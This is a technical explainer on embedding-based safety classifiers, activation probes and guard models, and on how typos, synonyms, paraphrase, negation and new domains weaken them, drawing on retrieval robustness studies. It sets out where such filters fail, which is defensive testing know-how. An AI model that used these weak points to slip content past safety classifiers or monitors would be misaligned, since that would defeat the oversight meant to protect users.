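# Robustness of embedding-based safety classifiers under distribution shift

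## Safety classifiers built on embeddings and what can shift beneath them

A safety classifier is a program that sorts messages or images into harmful and harmless. Chatbot companies run one on users' requests, image generators on the prompts or the finished pictures, and online platforms on what people post. In many of these classifiers, a language model first turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller program classifies the text from those numbers alone. This takes little computation and often works well on data that resemble the training data. But the classifier can't use any information that the embedding leaves out, and replacing the language model changes the classifier's input even if users send the same messages.

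Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use. Ordinary shift can occur when users take up a new subject, a company rewrites its policy, or a supplier retires a model. Deliberate attempts to get past filters are a separate problem.

### From text to embedding

The model that does the conversion, called the encoder, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates each token's vector in turn, using the vectors of other tokens in the text. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. A text of 50 tokens has 50 hidden states after the last layer, and the encoder reduces them to one vector in a step called pooling.

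Mean pooling averages all the hidden states. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which makes sense in a language model that works from left to right, because only the final token's state can reflect the whole text. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) append a special end marker to the text and use its hidden state in the last layer, which gives vectors of 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. The evidence on which method is better is mixed. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), mean pooling gave the best results, ahead of a method that learns how much weight to give each token. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025), an added end marker did consistently worse than the plain last token on clustering tasks. Someone who buys a finished encoder also gets its developer's choice of pooling method. That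 choice can matter for a safety filter because a harmful sentence of 20 tokens contributes only one hundredth of a mean over 2,000 tokens.

Most encoders then normalise the vector, dividing it by its own length so that the result has length 1. Only its direction still carries information. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

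Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide says its two current text models return 1,536 and 3,072 by default. Developers can remove numbers from the end to save storage, but if they shorten the vectors themselves, they must rescale them to length 1.

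Training determines which texts end up close together. Zhang and colleagues show the model a query, a text that matches it and several that do not, and minimise

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where *q* is the query, *d*⁺ the matching text, τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts, and *Z* the sum of the same exponential over the matching and the mismatched texts. The loss falls when the matching pair moves together and the others move apart. Harm does not appear in it. A parent who asks which household chemicals are poisonous and a person who wants to poison somebody may write sentences that a good search engine ought to treat as near neighbours.

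### Four designs

The simplest filter stores the embeddings of some known harmful examples, or of short descriptions of harmful subjects, and flags any new item whose cosine similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold. It needs no training and hardly any labels, and the operator can cover a new subject by adding one vector. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a filter of this type, which uses CLIP, an encoder that maps images and text into the same space. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 sensitive concepts in the filter's list. Such filters are weak because the way encoders learn makes closeness measure shared subject matter at least as much as shared intent.

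A second design puts a small trained classifier, the head, on top of a frozen encoder, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. The head is often a logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}}$$

from the embedding *e*. Training has to find only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, which for an embedding of 3,072 numbers makes 3,073 values, so a modest set of labelled examples can be enough. *AISA* (2026), which sorts accident reports from highway construction, gives exactly this reason for the choice: fine-tuning a language model takes computing power and labels that civil engineers often lack. In content moderation, *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) pairs OpenAI's embeddings with logistic regression to label Arabic prompts as safe or unsafe, and this was the best of the combinations it compared. The encoding is cheap too. At OpenAI's listed rate of 62,500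 pages per dollar for its smaller model, a million requests of one page each cost $16, and about $104 with the larger one. Sometimes the encoding costs nothing extra. The classifier in *InGuard* (2026) works on vectors that an image generator's own text encoder has to produce in any case.

An activation probe saves even more, because it is a head that reads the hidden states of the language model answering the user as that model processes the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest multiplies each token's hidden state at a middle layer by a weight vector and averages the results. Monitoring every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double the running cost, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because the hidden states already exist.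 The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has put probes into service. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar result for a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, which almost matched a separate fine-tuned classifier at stopping attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

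The most resource-intensive design is the guard model, a whole language model or encoder fine-tuned to label text. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) introduces Breeze Guard, an eight-billion-parameter model whose language part was trained to answer from a fixed set of labels covering six kinds of risk specific to Taiwan. Fine-tuning can change the model's internal vectors, so the model can learn local cues that a general-purpose embedding may not capture. This design requires a large labelled dataset and a full run of a second model for each request. LoRA is a less demanding form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged; *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares it with full fine-tuning for prompt-safety classifiers.

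### Scores, thresholds and rare harm

Most of these filters produce a score and act when it exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC is convenient because it does not depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of the same width. A filter with an AUC of 0.95 then catches only half of the harmful items when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Catching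 90% at that FPR takes an AUC of about 0.995. Many evaluations therefore report the true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR, which is the share of harmful items caught at that threshold.

Even a filter that scores well on that measure can raise many false alarms. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter with 90% TPR at 1% FPR catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are right. If the scores follow the bell curves above and the operator raises the threshold until the FPR is 0.1%, the filter catches roughly 700 harmful requests and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones. About 41% of its flags are then right, but it also misses about 200 more harmful requests.

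One harmful request in a thousand is a reasonable assumption. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of how rare harm is in a commercial service. It describes OpenAI's moderation system, a guard model that starts from a GPT model and ends in eight small heads, one per category. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% concerned self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. In a random sample of production traffic, 3.4% carried an undesired label of any kind. With the same 90% TPR and 1% FPR, about 76% of flags would be correct at the 3.4% rate, about 3.5% at the self-harm rate and 1.5% at the rate for hateful threats. These rates of harm come from one company's mostly English traffic in 2022 and may not hold elsewhere, so operators have to measure their own.

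The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares probes with other classifiers at a fixed refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack less than half as heavily as a missed attack. They accept some false alarms for security professionals in order to avoid them for other users.

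A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequency of harm, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration is independent of ranking. Halving every score of a well-calibrated classifier leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the scores too low to match the frequency of harm. Calibration matters most where the score determines which of several responses to use, such as blocking a request outright or sending it to a human reviewer.

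### What can shift

Input shift is a change in what reaches the classifier while the encoder stays the same, and its most familiar kind is new topics or styles. Qu and colleagues studied the shift from photographs to AI-generated pictures. The generated images were noisier and often artistic in style, and they sometimes arranged several scenes in a grid. Classifiers trained only on real-world images, including NSFW_Detector, a linear head on CLIP, were less effective on the generated images.

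The difference between public datasets and real traffic can do similar damage before a filter is deployed. OpenAI's production texts were much longer than the Wikipedia and Twitter posts that fill academic datasets. When Markov and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on production traffic, its area under the precision-recall curve for self-harm was 0.063, where 1 is perfect. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production samples, the score rose to 0.621. They also found that the model had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. It gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. This shortcut would have raised the model's score on a test set drawn from the same tweets. They advise using public data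 for a rough first version and collecting labels from one's own traffic as soon as possible, since academic data can hurt the model later on. The production test set is private, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures, but the advice does not depend on their exact size.

The share of harmful traffic can change while harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. This changes precision and calibration but leaves TPR and FPR the same. OpenAI's labelling procedure selected suspicious samples, and about 40% of them carried an undesired label, against 3.4% of random samples. If a well-calibrated logistic regression is trained on data that is 40% harmful and then applied to traffic that is 3.4% harmful, the odds of harm fall by a factor of about 19, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of roughly 5%. An operator who knows both shares can correct for this by rescaling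 the odds, but the correction is only approximate if the training samples were also unusually suspicious examples of their class, as OpenAI's were.

The meaning of "harmful" can also change while the texts and their vectors stay the same. OpenAI's rules classify "I will kill you" as violence, but a publisher of crime novels would want it left alone. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. OpenAI's model did better on the test set that OpenAI had labelled (0.797 against 0.691 for hate), and Perspective did better on toxicity in comments from Jigsaw, the group that develops Perspective (0.977 against 0.930). Some of that gap reflects different definitions rather than skill. Improving the encoder doesn't resolve such a disagreement, because somebody still has to relabel examples under the new rule.

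Representation change occurs when someone replaces or retrains the encoder, so that the same inputs receive different vectors. Google's *Embeddings* guide warns that the vectors of its two Gemini embedding models are incompatible and that customers who upgrade must embed all their data again. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a head trained on the old vectors will accept the new ones without an error, but its scores may be both confident and wrong. Operators who monitor only confidence will miss this failure. A smaller version of the problem can also arise within one model. Google recommends putting a short task description before each text, and a team that changes this description also changes the vectors.

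How often this happens depends on the design. The owner of a guard model holds its weights and can keep them unchanged for years, while an activation probe receives new vectors every time the working model is updated. For customers of an embedding service, the supplier decides when the encoder changes. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists April 1, 2027 as the retirement date for the text encoders text-embedding-004 and text-embedding-005, and any filter that uses either one will need a new encoder by then.

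## How retrieval embeddings fail on unfamiliar text

Much of the evidence on how embeddings behave with unfamiliar text comes from search engines. A dense retriever is a search system that computes one embedding for the query and one for each document, then ranks the documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. An operator can compute the document embeddings in advance and so search millions of documents quickly. But the encoder never processes the query and the document together, so each document's single embedding has to hold whatever might matter to any later query.

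### What contrastive training rewards

Developers train such encoders with the contrastive loss described earlier, which pulls a query towards a matching text and pushes it away from mismatched ones, called negatives. Most negatives cost nothing extra. In a batch of *B* pairs of queries and documents, the documents belonging to the other *B* − 1 queries serve as negatives for each query. The loss also determines how hard it pushes against each of them. If *s*ⱼ is the cosine between the query and a mismatched text *j*, then

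$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{Z}$$

so the push is proportional to the text's share of the sum *Z*. Take τ = 0.05, a matching text at a cosine of 0.70 and one mismatched text. If the mismatched text is about something else and has a cosine of 0.10, its share is about six millionths. If it has a cosine of 0.68, its share is 40%. Once the encoder has moved a text on another subject out of the way, that text teaches it almost nothing more.

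*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, describes random negatives as teaching only a coarse separation of topics. In a random batch of web searches, the right passage is usually the only one about its subject, so an encoder can find it by topic and vocabulary alone. Developers therefore add hard negatives, passages that share many words with the query but do not answer it, to force the encoder to look past keywords. However, automatic selection often picks up correct answers that nobody has labelled, and the encoder then learns to separate texts that belong together. An encoder learns only the distinctions that its negatives require, and passages that share the query's subject and wording but have the opposite intent are probably rare among them.

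### BEIR and the lead of word matching

For years, the main baseline for retrieval was BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s that uses no embeddings. It scores a document by the query words the document contains, giving more points for rare words and adjusting for the document's length. Early dense retrievers could match "car" with "automobile", which BM25 cannot do, and they outperformed BM25 on data similar to their training data.

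*BEIR* (2021) tested whether that lead carried over to other data by running ten retrieval systems on the benchmark's 18 datasets, which range from biomedical search to fact checking. The test is "zero-shot", which *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) defines as evaluation on tasks and domains for which the system has had no training data. BM25 was a robust baseline, and dense retrievers often did worse than other approaches. The systems with the best average results process the query and document together or compare them token by token, which takes far more computation.

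Shah and colleagues explain the result by how each system handles an unfamiliar term. BM25 compares strings, so a new drug name matches itself. A dense encoder has to place the name in a space it learned from other text, and may put the name near unrelated concepts. Rare names cause a similar error, in which the encoder correctly represents a question as asking for a place but returns the wrong place. The explanation is plausible, but the survey offers it as an interpretation and does not test it.

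Early dense retrievers were also sensitive to small changes in a query. *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares BM25 with DPR, one of the first dense retrievers built on the language model BERT. On unaltered claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, BM25 scored 50.1 and DPR 52.9. Misspellings lowered BM25's score by 36% and DPR's by 54%. Replacing words with near-synonyms lowered the scores by 21% and 34%, respectively. Removing common words such as "the" and "of" lowered BM25's score only slightly, to 49.2, but lowered DPR's to 32.4.

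Newer retrievers have reversed the ranking. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested BM25 and eight dense retrievers, six built on large language models and two smaller encoders of an older type, on 30 datasets from four benchmarks in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The scores below are nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. MS MARCO consists of web searches. BRIGHT contains questions, many of them long posts from technical forums, whose answers take reasoning to recognise.

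| Retriever | Type | MS MARCO | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 40.2 | 42.0 | 14.5 |
| Contriever | smaller encoder | 58.3 | 47.3 | 15.0 |
| BGE-M3 | smaller encoder | 57.8 | 50.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 | general-purpose, large | 64.8 | 64.9 | 22.7 |
| Linq | general-purpose, large | 64.2 | 62.2 | 24.2 |
| GTE | general-purpose, large | 64.4 | 62.8 | 23.3 |
| ReasonIR | reasoning-tuned, large | 53.3 | 52.7 | 24.3 |
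| DIVER | reasoning-tuned, large | 54.5 | 53.5 | 29.0 |
| ReasonEmbed | reasoning-tuned, large | 55.2 | 48.3 | 37.9 |

BM25 now comes first on only one of the 30 datasets, a collection of arguments called Touché-2020, where it scores 44.4 and the best dense retriever scores 35.7. These results don't establish that dense retrievers can handle unfamiliar text, because recent encoders have trained on so much varied text that BEIR may no longer be very unfamiliar to them. Outsiders often can't check this. GTE's training details, for example, are unpublished.

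### Why plain averages mislead

An average over such different datasets is hard to interpret. One of the 30 has 43 queries and another has 10,000. If every dataset counts equally, each query in the small one weighs more than 200 times as much as a query in the large one. If every query counts equally, a few large datasets determine the average. The datasets also vary in difficulty, with the best retriever scoring 95 on FEVER and 16 on a set of competition mathematics problems. If the average on Wikipedia datasets differs from the average on forum datasets, it is therefore unclear whether the cause is the source of the text or the difficulty of the questions.

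Li and colleagues therefore fitted linear mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that separates these influences. They model the score *y* of one retriever on one query as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta^{M} + \beta^{F} + \beta^{M\times F} + u + v + \epsilon$$

Here β₀ is the overall level, β^M is the effect of the retriever, β^F is the effect of a condition such as the source of the text, and β^{M×F} is the extra effect of that retriever under that condition. The terms *u* and *v* account for the difficulty of the dataset and of the individual query, and ε is the remaining variation. The fitted model gives an estimate of how each retriever would score under each condition on a dataset of average difficulty.

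They fitted the model three times, once each for 11 kinds of task, eight kinds of query and five sources of text. The three general-purpose retrievers scored highest each time, averaging 47.9 to 49.1 across kinds of task, compared with 30.4 for BM25 and 36.9 and 38.3 for the smaller encoders. The source of the text had no clear effect common to all retrievers (p = 0.054), but it very strongly affected the differences between their scores. Results on Wikipedia text are therefore a poor guide to which encoder will do best on forum posts.

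The reasoning-tuned retrievers show what the study calls a "specialization tax". ReasonEmbed was the best system on nine of the 12 BRIGHT datasets. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of everyday questions, it scored 48.5, while the other large retrievers scored between 81.0 and 90.2. On BEIR as a whole, it scored 16.6 points lower than Qwen3's embedding model. Both are built on Qwen3 language models, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

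The adjusted estimates make this loss look even worse, but some of them need caution. ReasonEmbed's estimate for forum text is 4.5, yet its raw scores on the nine forum datasets range from 35.5 to 56.4. The low estimate seems to reflect Quora, which supplies 10,000 of the roughly 11,400 forum queries, because the regression has no term that lets the gap between two retrievers vary across forum datasets. Weighted by number of queries, ReasonEmbed's raw scores trail Qwen3's by an average of 35.3 points, exactly the difference between Qwen3's estimate of 39.8 and ReasonEmbed's 4.5. The near-zero estimates for how-to questions (0.2) and requests for advice (0.8) may have the same cause. The raw scores show a loss from specialization, but not near-complete failure on forum text.

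### Small edits that keep the meaning

Li and colleagues also changed the queries themselves and measured the relative drop in each dense retriever's score:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{edited}}}{s_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

They tested five kinds of query edit on four datasets, repeating each test with five random seeds. Misspelling changes one keyword of more than three letters, such as by dropping a letter or swapping two adjacent letters. Reordering swaps two words. Synonymizing replaces one content word with a near-synonym from a dictionary or a table of word vectors. Paraphrasing rewrites the whole query, either by translating it into another language and back or by using a model trained to paraphrase. "Naturalizing" removes all common function words, turning "where does the donkey talk in the bible" into "donkey talk bible".

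The retrievers differed most in how well they handled typing errors. On MS MARCO, Contriever lost about 42% of its score and BGE-M3 about 17%, while the general-purpose retrievers built on large language models lost 6–12%. The reasoning-tuned retrievers DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost roughly 27%, although they are also built on large language models. The general-purpose models may have done better because large language models were trained on so much misspelled web text, but the reasoning-tuned models' results show that later training can undo this benefit. Typing errors can also affect activation probes.

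Replacing words with synonyms hurt every retriever. Performance on MS MARCO dropped by 22–27%, and the newest models did little better than the old ones. Some of this loss may come from clumsy substitutions rather than from synonyms in general. In the study's example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" becomes "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is ungrammatical. Substitutions by a careful human editor would probably cause smaller drops.

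Paraphrasing queries lowers retrieval performance by 13–20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The difference is likely due to query length, which averages six words on MS MARCO and nearly 18 on HotpotQA. When some words change, a longer query has more unchanged words to convey its meaning. Short chatbot messages may be similarly vulnerable to paraphrasing.

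The two remaining edits produced less consistent results. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, swapping two words lowered Contriever's performance by only about 3% and lowered that of several of the large retrievers by more. Removing function words lowered BGE-M3's performance on the same dataset by about 20%, the largest drop of any retriever. No retriever was the most stable under every edit, although GTE came closest. A single robustness score would hide these differences, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting each edit and each dataset separately. All their data are in English.

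### Crowded directions

In many language models, embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. The opposite property, angular uniformity, means that the vectors point in many different directions. The average cosine similarity between random pairs of texts measures this property, and a lower average means higher uniformity.

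Li and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs for each of seven retrievers and compared the average cosine with the drops described above. Retrievers with more crowded embeddings, meaning a higher average cosine, had larger drops. On MS MARCO the correlation was 0.91 for misspellings, 0.92 for reordering and 0.97 for synonyms. On Natural Questions it was 0.92 for misspellings and 0.85 for synonyms. The correlation was weaker on HotpotQA. Drops from paraphrasing had no consistent link with the average cosine, so the measure seems to reflect sensitivity to changes in individual words more than to rewording as a whole. Seven retrievers are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their geometry.

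The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model on MS MARCO with an added penalty for high cosines between documents. The average cosine on FiQA, a set of financial questions, fell from 0.801 to 0.139, and search quality stayed at 35.5. But the model did not become consistently more stable under any of the five edits. Crowding can therefore serve as a warning sign of instability, but reducing crowding does not reliably make the model more stable.

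Some simple algebra suggests why. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean vector:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} e_i \cdot e_j = \|\bar{e}\|^2$$

A high average cosine can thus come from one component that all the embeddings share. Subtracting this component lowers the average cosine but leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged. The component need not affect a logistic regression head, because it adds the same amount to every score, and the constant *b* can cancel that amount. Fine-tuning may have changed the embeddings in this way, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

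Crowding more directly affects a filter that flags anything close enough to a stored harmful example. A threshold of 0.75 will flag most unrelated texts if their average cosine similarity is 0.8, but may flag almost none if the average is 0.14. An operator therefore has to choose the threshold for each encoder and check it on ordinary traffic.

### Larger models and more data

Larger models in the Qwen3 family are somewhat more robust. The loss from misspellings on Natural Questions fell from 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Size helped less, and less consistently, with reordering and paraphrases. It is also a poor predictor of robustness across families, since ReasonEmbed also has 8 billion parameters but handled typing errors on MS MARCO much worse than Qwen3 did.

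Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied the effect of size on unfamiliar domains. They trained BERT-type retrievers with 0.5 to 87 million parameters on up to 480,000 pairs of queries and passages, then tested the English ones on BEIR without further training. The loss *L* on unfamiliar data followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

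$$L(N) = \left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu} + \delta$$

where *M*, μ and δ are constants fitted to the results and δ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes. A second power law with the same form described the effect of the amount of training data. Larger models did better on unfamiliar domains, but the improvement was more gradual than on the domain they had trained on. More training data helped more.

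A joint fit gives rough estimates of these effects, although its robustness measure also includes results on deliberately altered documents. The exponent for model size is 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for performance on familiar data. Where model size is the limiting factor, doubling it would remove about 7% of the avoidable loss in robustness and about 23% of the avoidable loss on familiar data. The exponent for training data is 0.78 for robustness, so doubling the data would remove about 42% of the avoidable loss in robustness where data is the limiting factor. This suggests adding training data before increasing model size if an encoder needs to handle new domains.

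Not all of the data needs human labels, either. When the researchers replaced human-written queries with queries generated by a language model, performance on unfamiliar domains was close to that with manual labels, which still gave the best results. It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to current encoders, because the largest model in the experiments had about one hundredth of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter encoder. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues extend their curves to a model of 175 billion parameters, about 2,000 times larger than any they trained, so that estimate deserves little weight.

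### Negation

The edits so far keep the meaning, so a good encoder should barely move the vector, but it should move the vector a lot when negation changes the meaning. An encoder that has learned to match topic and vocabulary will tend to place "I want to hurt him" and "I don't want to hurt him" close together, because they share the same subject and almost every word. "I'd like to see him suffer" is closer in meaning to "I want to hurt him" but shares fewer words with it.

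*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness. It describes earlier experiments in which BERT and two related models still had difficulty with negation after fine-tuning on extra pairs containing it.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests which changes of meaning encoders miss. Each test case has three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a "foil" that keeps most of the original's words but changes its meaning. In one case, the original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", and the foil is the original with "don't" inserted before "need". An encoder passes if its embedding of the original is closer to that of the paraphrase than to that of the foil.

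A program produced the foils by converting each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changing one element of the graph and turning the result back into text. A second model then discarded every foil that did not clearly contradict the original. Two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98–100% of them. The final test had about 13,000 triplets, and the researchers ran 29 encoders on it.

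| Edit | Example of the change | Share of cases in which encoders failed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "big" becomes "small" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | the snake bites the tiger; the tiger bites the snake | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | the snake bites the tiger; the snake bites | 10.3% |
| More general word | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

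Encoders got nearly a third of the cases wrong in which a sentence's meaning was reversed. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so encoders do register negation to some extent. Vocabulary also affects their scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average word overlap between an original and its paraphrase is 0.9 in one source of paraphrases and 0.4 in the other. All 29 encoders scored lower on the second source, where shared words no longer pointed to the right answer. The best encoder's score fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and that of a popular small one, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

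Leaderboards are only a partial guide to this ability. The 29 encoders' ranking on this test had a correlation of 0.54 with their ranking on MTEB, a large general benchmark for embeddings, and the small model that led its size class on MTEB in October 2024 came about twentieth. Most of the encoders tested are small and now old, so the results may overstate the error rates of a current model with billions of parameters. However, the test only requires an encoder to score the paraphrase above the foil. An encoder that gives them cosines of 0.93 and 0.92 passes, but a filter with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would treat both as matches.

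An embedding can carry information about a negation even when its cosine with the un-negated text is high. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that map images and text into one space and subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was 31% as long as a full embedding. For two vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, which explains why a similarity search treats them as near-duplicates. But the differences for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Adding "not" therefore shifts an embedding in a fairly regular way that the similarity score largely fails to capture. A classifier head trained on enough negated examples could in principle learn to use this direction, and developers can also train the encoder itself to distinguish negated text. The result comes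 from short phrases and image–text models, so it may not hold for long messages in a text encoder.

### Failures to test for in a safety classifier

The retrieval results suggest five tests for any classifier built on embeddings. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases should leave its decision unchanged, so the tester can compare scores before and after the edit. Negation can change the correct label, so a person has to relabel each edited text. Text from a new domain has no earlier version to compare with, so it needs new labelled examples. The last column gives performance losses in search or comparison tests, which are reasons to run each test but don't predict a classifier's error rate.

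| Failure | How to test for it | Result in retrieval or similarity tests |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | Collect labelled texts on a subject, or from a source, that the training data lack | ReasonEmbed led on BRIGHT but trailed Qwen3 by 16.6 points on BEIR |
| Typo | Change one letter in one important word | Losses from 6% to 42% on MS MARCO |
| Synonym | Replace one important word and check that the sentence still reads naturally | Losses of 22–27% on MS MARCO |
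| Paraphrase | Reword the whole text, and report short and long texts separately | Losses of 13–20% on short queries and about 3% on long ones |
| Negation | Add or remove "not", or replace a word with its opposite | Encoders preferred the wrong sentence in 29–31% of cases |

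## When a retrieval failure reaches a safety classifier

A search engine and a safety classifier can use the same embeddings and still fail on different texts. An edit may ruin the search results without changing the classifier's decision, or reverse the decision while hardly affecting the search. The outcome depends largely on the direction in which the edit moves the embedding.

### How an edit changes a score

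Suppose an edit moves a text's embedding from *x* to *x* + Δ. A linear head, such as logistic regression, computes the score *w* · *x* + *b*, so the edit changes the score by

$$\big(w\cdot(x+\Delta)+b\big)-\big(w\cdot x+b\big)=w\cdot\Delta$$

Only the part of Δ that lies along *w* changes the score. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with *w* (1 divided by the square root of 1,024), so most of a random movement would not affect the score. But real edits are not random, and a change of tone or subject may move the embedding largely along *w*.

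The same formula applies to a new domain if Δ is the average difference between familiar and new texts. A shift along *w* then raises or lowers all the scores together, and the old threshold is wrong even if harmful texts still score above harmless ones.

Cosine similarity behaves differently. For vectors of length 1,

$$\cos(x,x')=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x'\|^2$$

so the similarity between a text and its edited version depends on how far the embedding moved, in whatever direction. A search engine also compares each query with many documents. Whether document *d*₁ ranks above *d*₂ for query *q* depends on *q* · (*d*₁ − *d*₂), and every pair of documents has its own difference vector. In a large collection, moving the query in almost any direction will probably change the order of some pair. Search results therefore respond to movement in many directions and a linear head to movement in one, which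 makes retrieval losses a poor forecast of a head's losses.

### Erased distinctions, minor directions and shortcuts

Sometimes the encoder has nearly erased the distinction that the filter needs. If a harmful text *x* and a harmless text *x'* have almost the same embedding, no choice of weights separates them well, because the gap between their scores has an upper limit:

$$|w\cdot x-w\cdot x'|\le\|w\|\,\|x-x'\|$$

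Two texts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 are 0.02 apart in embedding space. To give one a 10% probability of harm and the other 90%, a classifier head must score them 4.4 apart, which requires a weight vector with a length of at least 220. Weights that large also magnify incidental differences in wording or punctuation, so the head's scores on new texts become erratic. The retrieval failure then reaches the classifier, and the operator must replace or fine-tune the encoder.

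An embedding can also preserve a distinction in a direction that contributes little to the cosine. For example, embeddings might have two coordinates, one for topic and one for polarity (whether the text is for or against the act it describes). A text that urges an attack has the embedding (0.99, 0.14), and a text that opposes it has (0.99, −0.14). Their cosine is about 0.96, so a gate that treats any two texts with a cosine above 0.9 as equivalent would treat these two as equivalent. A classifier head that puts all its weight on the second coordinate separates them with a threshold at zero.

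How well the head separates the texts depends on the noise. If other features of the texts add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the polarity coordinate, each text lies 1.4 standard deviations from the threshold, and the head misclassifies about 8% of cases. Its AUC is 0.98, but it catches only 68% of the harmful texts at a 1% FPR. The error rate is 0.3% with noise of 0.05 and 32% with noise of 0.3, so a weak distinction differs from an erased one only in degree.

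Negation seems to survive in this way in at least some encoders. *Similarity Is Not Logic* examined image–text encoders and found that the vector "not" adds to a phrase ranked images in the correct order 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was stronger for "not a" than for "no", so a head trained on one phrasing may do worse on another. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* proposes a partial remedy that leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses a weighted cosine that emphasizes the dimensions carrying negation, with one setting to balance negation against general meaning. A trained head is more flexible because it can learn a separate positive or negative weight for every dimension.

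Search and safety classification can need opposite behaviour from an encoder. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well encoders find fact-checks for edited claims. Encoders trained mainly to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as Sentence-T5, lost a lot of retrieval performance when the claim was negated. A fact-check is usually relevant whether a post repeats a claim or denies it, so a large change in the embedding under negation is a fault in search, though a safety classifier may need that change.

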